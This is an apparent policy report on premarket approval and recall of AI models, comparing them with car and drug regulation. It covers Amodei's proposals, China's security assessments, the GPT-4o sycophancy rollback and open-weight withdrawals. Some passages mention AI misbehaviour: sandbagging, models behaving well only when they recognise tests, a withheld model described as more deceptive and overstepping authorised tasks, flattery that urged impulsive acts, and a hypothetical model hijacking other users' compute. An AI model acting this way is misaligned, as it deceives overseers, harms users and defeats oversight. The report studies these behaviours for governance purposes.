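Requiring approval before sale makes Europe slower. Tesla began releasing test versions of Full Self-Driving to American customers in October 2020, but no European authority had approved the system for sale by the end of 2025. European drivers went without any benefits it had, though other road users there were not exposed to its mistakes. The approval requirement could also delay a good safety correction that changed an approved feature.

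Type approval has the same statistical problem. An authority that test-drives a car for a few weeks can find out that it ignores red lights, but not that it fails once in 10,000 encounters with school buses. The newer international rules therefore add audits of how the maker manages safety, and require the maker to monitor its cars and report problems after approval. In June 2026 a United Nations body approved a global technical regulation for automated driving, with support from China, the EU, Japan and the United States. Covington notes that the regulation will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes it into a rule.

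China also controls updates directly. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the government before releasing them. An update that changes a car's main approved characteristics needs new approval, and a carmaker may not use an update to conceal a defect. In April 2025, after a Xiaomi car crashed and killed three people, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop testing unfinished driving features on customers and to send fewer updates.

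Chinese regulators still need recalls. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 cars to correct their motorway driving assistance with an over-the-air update. In April 2026 a malfunction stopped more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in traffic in Wuhan, The Next Web reported. Cars that share software or a control centre can fail at the same time, leaving a regulator no early cases to learn from.

### American standards in 2026

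In 2026 NHTSA rewrote parts of its vehicle standards, mostly to remove requirements. In June it issued 14 final rules that deleted obsolete text, and it delayed new seat-belt warnings until September 2028. It also proposed that cars designed never to have a human driver should not need a visible gear display, windscreen wipers or a brake pedal. These cars could carry the tyre label on the left side instead of the "driver's side", but would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars.

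These changes make sense in themselves, since a car doesn't need wipers if nobody is looking through the windscreen. Until they take effect, a company such as Zoox, which builds robotaxis without manual controls, needs an exemption before it can charge for rides. Zoox applied for one in September 2025 and was still waiting in mid-2026.

None of the changes involves testing how the software drives. On 26 June NHTSA also withdrew a Biden-era proposal for a voluntary programme to oversee automated vehicles. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme was too weak.

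There is some pressure, however, for new safety rules. In March the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot write rules, reported on two fatal crashes involving driver assistance. It blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the software and recommended that NHTSA regulate such systems. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would let makers remove manual controls and would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles. Covington describes the path to any comprehensive federal framework as still uncertain.

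## Proposals to approve AI models before release, 2017 to 2026

No American law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. They decide when a model is ready, much as carmakers decide when to send out new driving software. Since 2017, lawyers, researchers and, later, the chief executive of an AI company have proposed premarket approval, often citing the FDA as an example. China has had a form of premarket approval since 2023.

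### An FDA for algorithms

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell or distribute them. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, was concerned with programs that learn from data, because even their makers struggle to explain the mistakes these programs make. In 2011, for example, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities. IBM's engineers could suggest several reasons but didn't know which was right, and they had no ready way to stop Watson from repeating the mistake. Tutt expected such failures to become common and thought criminal law and lawsuits for damages would not deal with them adequately.

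Under Tutt's scheme, a company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that it had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. It could not sell an algorithm that did not meet these requirements. Tutt left the threshold for approval to the agency, which would sort algorithms by complexity and develop standards with the industry.

Unlike a program that finds collapsed lungs, a chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions has no single "intended use", and no trial could cover everything people will ask of it.

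Later proposals therefore looked at what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) dealt with "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and that models can spread quickly beyond the reach of safeguards.

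Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test whether a model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control. Outside experts would examine the model too. Depending on the results, the developer would release the model freely, release it with extra safeguards, or withhold it, and would repeat the assessment if important new information emerged after release. A government could enforce this by giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations, or by requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. But they said it was unclear what level of danger was too high, and that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a regulation.

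*Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, followed the FDA more closely. It proposed a series of approval gates at which the developer would have to prove that its model was safe enough to proceed. A regulator funded by fees from developers would examine the evidence directly, with help from independent evaluators. A model that failed would stay off the market until the developer supplied better evidence. Monitoring would continue after release.

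None of these proposals includes an equivalent of the pivotal drug trial, because developers and regulators have not agreed on such an experiment for general-purpose models.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. They would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

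Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, proposing controls that start before a model reaches any customer. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that government agencies or government-licensed private organisations would test for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that auditors would simulate cyberattacks to test whether an intruder could steal the model's weights. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company, with roughly an employee's access.

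Under Amodei's proposal, the government could stop a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. The government would also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

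The rules on internal use address a danger that cars and drugs do not present. A car does little harm while it is in the factory, but an AI agent may have access to its developer's computers months before customers can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. For several kinds of misalignment, it judges such harm more likely to come from the company's own use of the models than from customers' use. A rule that applied only at release would miss the larger risk from internal use.

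The plan has no numerical pass mark for safety. Its most definite number is the 60 to 90 days a company would have to wait before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

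On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It also measures ability, not safety, so a regulator could at most use it to decide when to demand stronger safeguards.

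Amodei would keep damages suits alongside the new rules. He writes that simply obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Shavell also argues for using both lawsuits and regulation.

### China's security assessment

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this works as an approval, because the regulator can refuse the filing. By the end of 2024 it had accepted filings for 302 services.

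The company assesses its own service or hires someone else to, and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials then test the service with their own questions before the central regulator decides whether to approve it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed its first attempt without learning clearly why, and took months to pass.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets the pass marks for the company's assessment. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

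| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, inspected by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
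| Questions that the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The test questions have to cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of what the document calls core socialist values, such as content that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism. Others include discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. The last test in the table stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every awkward question. It includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious company might otherwise block.

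These numbers make the standard easy to apply, but a service can give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 test questions and still pass. With the smaller samples, a service can also pass by luck. One that correctly refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95% on a random sample of 300. The company also compiles its own bank of questions, so it can train the service to handle them, although that won't necessarily help with the questions that officials ask.

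The tests check a chatbot's answers, mostly against Chinese content rules. None of the five pass marks shows whether a model can plan a cyberattack, help somebody make a pathogen or deceive its developer. The tests would also miss much of the harm an AI agent could do with a password and access to a company's files. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without filing.

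Besides this pre-release check, China has rules for services already in use. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report the case to the authorities.

### Why a pass mark is hard to write

Tests can show that a model can do something much more easily than they can show that it never will. If a model writes a working cyberattack once, it is capable of writing one. If it fails, the testers may have worded the request badly or given it too little time, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

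Even a model's genuine failure in a test may be weak evidence of safety when users can make more attempts than testers. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. A laboratory that makes 50 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing no successes, while criminals who make 10,000 are almost certain to see at least one.

Later tools and uses also change the risk. A model that can only describe an attack becomes more dangerous when a customer connects it to software that can carry out the steps. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, even if doctors find new uses for it, but a model's abilities can improve after release as people find better ways to prompt it or train it further. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their assessments.

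The arithmetic from the Waymo school bus case also applies to AI models. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, a developer needs about 30 million test conversations without a failure. A model that met that standard could still misbehave nearly ten times a day if it handled 100 million conversations a day. Running 30 million conversations is easier than driving 30 million miles, but somebody has to check the answers, and the conversations have to resemble what real users will ask.

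*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score depends on how testers count correct answers. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. Four people attempted each of the 136 original questions, typically took about a minute and got 90.8% right. The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

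Some of that fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. But if a regulator set a pass mark of 95%, all five models would pass on single tries, and at least some would fail on consistency. The exam reveals little about dangerous abilities, because it tests everyday reliability and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A safety test that asks each question only once could still overstate a model's reliability in the same way.

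Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, shows how a developer might argue that a model is safe when no test can settle the question. The report claims that severe, hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models. Its arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour into a model, the way the company trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they justify a stronger one if they fail for different reasons. However, a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine several of the arguments at once. The report lists this as a limitation and notes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

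Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

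That finding is a serious problem for anyone designing a pre-release approval process, because a safety argument that relies on a model's limited abilities stops holding as models improve. The review was fairly light, however. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Thresholds can be as hard to apply as to write. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR had much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July. If informed reviewers can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a regulator that blocks a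 release for crossing it should expect a court challenge. NHTSA lost a similar case in 1972 over its imprecise crash-test dummies.

### OpenAI stops its own release

Imperfect tests can still stop a bad release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal testing had shown it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). The company had planned to release it in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

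The decision shows that pre-release tests can find a serious fault in a finished product, and that a company will sometimes act on the results at a commercial cost. That cost may have been modest, since OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's decision to hold this model back is weaker evidence that companies can be left to approve their own models. OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result, and it could lower the mark if a rival pulled ahead. It also had a business reason for the decision, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A company has less reason to withhold a model that serves its customers well but endangers other people, just as carmakers had little reason to protect pedestrians from tall pickup trucks.

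### Delay, cost and capture

Delays from premarket approval hurt AI developers more than companies in most other industries. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that delayed all of them equally would affect their relative positions less, but it would not bind developers abroad. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips and data centres.

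A deadline for the regulator would limit delays, but it could also make review before release useless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework for this reason. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, much as drug companies could start selling a drug before 1962 if the regulator had not acted in time. The institute concludes that such a review can be only as effective as CAISI's staff and equipment allow. It adds that, because there are roughly five frontier developers, the government might assess models faster itself than by building up a private industry of assessors.

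Compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell only one family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

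The point about fixed costs is sound. A hypothetical $5 million assessment would equal 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 50% for a start-up that earns $10 million. But the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt the start-up. If a new law kept those thresholds, Sacks's objection would apply mainly to companies that are already large.

However, a rule that exempts small developers based on revenue would miss a dangerous model from a small laboratory. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and adapt until few safeguards remain. A rule based on what a model can do would catch a dangerous one whatever the developer's size, but would require testing many more models.

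Like Sacks, Karpf (2026) suspects the company's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but doubts that the AI industry should police itself. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worries that an FDA-style agency could turn into "check-box certification", distract from enforcing existing law and give companies new opportunities for regulatory capture.

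Anthropic's stake in Amodei's plan is a good reason to keep the company from writing the details, but it doesn't make the plan a bad one. The plan would give the government power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. Public agencies could choose the tests and publish the reasons for their decisions. Fees set by law would pay for this work without letting developers choose their examiner.

Rules can also go out of date. Many laws and proposals identify powerful models by the computing used to train them, but better data and methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Companies also keep changing their own tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, announced revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A legislature could let an agency update the thresholds, but the rules would then be less predictable. *Regulating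 Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the EU's flexible category of "systemic risk" leaves companies to decide much of what the term covers.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes licensing in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* as one part of an "onslaught" of proposed AI rules that also includes audits, labels and wider liability. The institute is partly concerned about the combined burden of these rules, since each may look manageable on its own.

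### Published safety plans in California and New York

As a middle course, two American states require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not require them to get government approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold that Anthropic proposed for federal law. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report with a summary of its risk assessments.

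Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A developer that breaks the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

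New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

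Both laws work somewhat like self-certification, except that the company also writes the standard. A vague plan is easy to obey, so a developer that makes precise promises runs a greater risk of being penalized for breaking them. California's maximum penalty is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Neither law lets the state withdraw a dangerous model.

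Published safety plans let outsiders compare companies' thresholds, and incident reports give officials some of the kinds of evidence that NHTSA gets from crash reports. A later approval requirement or recall system would need this information. The approach has also spread. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that safety plans, public disclosure and risk assessments recur in state bills and in rules abroad.

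Congress could still override both states, and politicians in Washington have debated doing so since 2025. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

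## What it takes to recall an AI model, 2023 to 2026

On 25 July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should recall any AI system that broke certain rules, whether it had defamed a real person or helped terrorists build a biological weapon. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he would have kept the system off the market until its developer could show that it would never break the rule again. A company that didn't understand its own system might then go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to find out how the system worked.

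No current developer could meet that condition if a regulator took it literally, because no test can rule out a failure. Russell expected researchers to one day build AI that they could prove to be safe. Until then, a regulator would have to decide what failure rate to accept.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic hoped that tests would catch dangers before release, but he expected an unsafe model to pass them at least once. He therefore thought the law also needed a way to recall or modify models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, remembered from his time as a state attorney general that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled a product.

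A provider can recall a model that runs on its own computers without users having to do anything. Amodei said that a developer that controls a model can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off anyone who misuses it. Once the developer releases the model without such controls, he said, it is "entirely out of your hands".

### Five kinds of correction

Two months after the hearing, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out what a developer could do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. The three researchers worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed much of their method from cybersecurity. They sorted possible corrections into five kinds.

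| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on particular users | Block certain accounts, or serve only approved customers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Limits on abilities | Filter dangerous answers, or stop the model from setting its own sub-goals |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its machines, or destroy it |

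The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but O'Brien and colleagues meant companies to choose from it as needed, without following the order. A company can combine several corrections. The order is only rough because a low cap on prompts, for example, may hurt an ordinary business more than a ban on a few criminals' accounts.

A developer has to do most of the work of a recall before anything goes wrong. It has to list the dangers it expects and decide what evidence of each would trigger a correction, such as proof that somebody had used the model to design a new pathogen. In that case, the developer might restrict the model to approved safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older one until it had fixed the problem. Its contracts must allow this, or it could come under pressure to restore a dangerous model because it had promised constant service. Customers such as hospitals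 also need a fallback, which may be older software or human staff.

The response plan must also settle who can order a shutdown. *Deployment corrections* describes an invented case in which a hosted model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. When the share of answers that customers mark as unsatisfactory passes 3%, an automatic limit shuts out everyone except a few essential users, but they keep getting strange answers. It is 5 a.m. and the executives are asleep, so the head of the security team follows the plan and shuts the model down without asking them.

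A real company would have reasons to hesitate before recalling a model, since its customers might move to a rival whose model had the same fault, and some of those customers' own products would stop working. Early withdrawals were easier because businesses had not yet come to depend on the systems. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days in 2022. Companies still drop new features quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool a week.

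### What a provider can change in a hosted model

When a customer sends a question to a hosted model, the provider's software first checks the account and may run the question through a filter. It then adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, and passes everything to the model. The model's weights determine the answer, which may go through a second filter. The provider can change any of these parts without touching the customer's computer.

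| What the provider changes | Rough time | What the change may break |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Minutes | Products that innocent customers have built on the model |
| System prompt | Hours | The model's tone or behaviour in unrelated conversations |
| Filters | Hours to days | Legitimate requests that look like dangerous ones |
| Weights, by rollback | About a day | Improvements made since the earlier version |
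| Weights, by further training | Weeks | Abilities that had nothing to do with the fault |

The times for the system prompt and the rollback are how long OpenAI took in April 2025, and the others are estimates. The quick changes mostly limit a danger without removing its cause. If a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a filter can block most of the explanations, but the knowledge is still in the weights and a cleverly worded request may get past the filter. Further training can make the model refuse such requests more reliably. The developer then has to test the new version to check whether the training has caused other problems, as Waymo's new prediction method did with school buses.

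Some corrections also last longer than others. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, catalogue 48 ways to adapt a trained model and sort them partly by how long the change lasts. A change made by retraining lasts until someone alters the model again. An added instruction may apply to a single request or, if the provider keeps it in the standard set-up, to every request. Some direct edits to a model need almost no computing but can change its behaviour substantially, so the amount of computing a correction needs is a poor guide to its effect.

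A provider can also intervene only in the conversations that worry it. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional chats to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. This did not affect most conversations. But the system could switch models partway through a chat, and this practice became one of several complaints among people who had chosen GPT-4o, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

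### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from May 2024 to August 2025. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update, and all users had it by the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

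By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

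In the formula for harm from a defect, D was therefore about three days, R was about two, and the completion rate was practically 100%. Few physical products could match that. But N was very large, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollback also could not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment on the model's encouragement, and nobody knows how many people did.

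OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence that the update was sound because people tend to enjoy flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

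Better tests might have caught the fault. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of its release checks. Its safety tests could stop a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. After the rollback, the company added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if its metrics were good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

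OpenAI published this account voluntarily. A carmaker that corrected a safety defect in the same way would have had to file a recall.

A rollback also restores the earlier version's faults. Wu notes that OpenAI later described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. The April rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left people with a model that OpenAI came to regard as too likely to encourage such reliance.

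### The cost of removing a model that people rely on

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that there was no transition period. OpenAI was replacing an old product rather than recalling a dangerous one, but the reaction gives some idea of what users would lose in a sudden recall.

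In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025. In about 13% of them, people said they depended on GPT-4o for work. One person who used it as a creative partner called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". In about 27%, people expressed an emotional attachment to it, often as a friend or companion. Many people also resented having no say, and mentions of users' rights were more common in posts with complaints about losing the choice.

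These posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they show what upset the protesters but not how many users felt the same way. The protest soon led OpenAI to promise to bring GPT-4o back, and by 12 August every paying user could choose it again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

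On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked it, because free users had not been able to choose it since August 2025. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is likely to be more than 100,000 people.

Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface got more time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI gave them about three months' notice before retiring one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, in mid-February. Other versions of GPT-4o stayed available through the interface after the model left the chatbot, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* still said months later that customers could use the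 retired models there. But Wu found that OpenAI had never published a fixed copy of chatgpt-4o-latest. The newest fixed copy available dated from November 2024, so a business that had tuned its product to chatgpt-4o-latest had to start again with a different model.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from the longer dispute, up to March 2026, and concluded that a technically better model may not replace the old one for its users. A company planning a recall can reduce the harm to users by keeping earlier versions ready and telling customers which one to use. It can't always give notice, because a three-month wait is reasonable for a model that is merely old but far too long for one that is helping people make weapons.

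Customer pressure could also weaken a voluntary recall. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days because paying customers were unhappy, and a company that had removed a model for safety reasons might face the same demands. O'Brien and colleagues wanted an extremely high bar for restoring a model that could cause a catastrophe. A government order takes the decision away from the company, as happened in June 2026 when a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline.

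### Copies held by cloud companies

Companies other than the developer sometimes run hosted copies of a model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. A model can therefore disappear from its developer's app while businesses keep using it through a cloud company.

A recall has to cover these copies as well, and it isn't complete until the last partner has acted. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers keep a record of every company that holds their weights and require each one by contract to carry out any correction. They also suggested that developers and cloud companies agree in advance on who watches for which problems and who can shut the model down. Such a record would also help a regulator, since an order addressed only to the developer might miss some of the copies.

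Stolen copies are much harder to recall. If an intruder takes the weights of a hosted model, the developer can shut down its own service but not the thief's.

### What happens to weights after people download them

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can give copies to other people. Users often alter the model, compressing it to fit on a smaller computer, training it further, or merging it with a similar model by averaging their weights. They can also use its answers to train another model, which may pick up some of its abilities without containing any of its files.

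Modified copies of a model are hard to find. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, even though the model behaves almost exactly as before.

Meta lost control of LLaMA within days of announcing it in February 2023. Meta had meant to give the weights only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared on BitTorrent, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*. BitTorrent is a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this had little effect on the model's spread. In March, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had spent less than $600 training to follow instructions. They soon closed their public demonstration, partly because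 Alpaca made things up, but they had already published the data and code others needed to build their own.

Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2 is closer to a recall. On 15 April 2024 a team at the company published the weights of two WizardLM-2 models, then removed them about a day later. The team explained on X that it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check on whether a model produces abusive or offensive text. By then people had downloaded the weights, and they soon put copies back on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Cloud services began offering the larger model. Microsoft had released both models under the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence, so the people who shared them had permission.

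Microsoft said only that it had not finished testing WizardLM-2, not that the model was dangerous, so nobody had a strong reason to delete a copy. People might have cooperated more with a serious warning. Even so, within a day Microsoft had lost control of both the supply of the model and its use.

Google only partly withdrew Gemma, a family of open-weight models, in November 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with fake links to support it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models, and said it had never intended consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could download the weights.

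Closing one website was a reasonable way to protect people who might take Gemma's answers for facts. But it did not affect the copies already on other people's computers, which could still produce the same false accusation. In 2023, Russell had wanted recalls for offences including defamation, but Google could not recall Gemma in the way he had in mind.

A recall notice can still work for some defects. If a downloaded model writes insecure code, most users would want a corrected version and many would install one. But if the defect is that the model helps with cyberattacks, a person who wants that help would keep the old version. The completion rate in the formula treats all copies as equally dangerous, but when the harm comes from deliberate misuse, a recall could reach 95% of users and prevent almost none of it.

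Downloaded models can also endanger hosted ones. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, criminals use a leaked model to find ways around a hosted model's filters. The hosted model's developer can't fix the gaps fast enough and has to withdraw it from the market, while the leaked model remains in circulation.

### Partial controls on open weights

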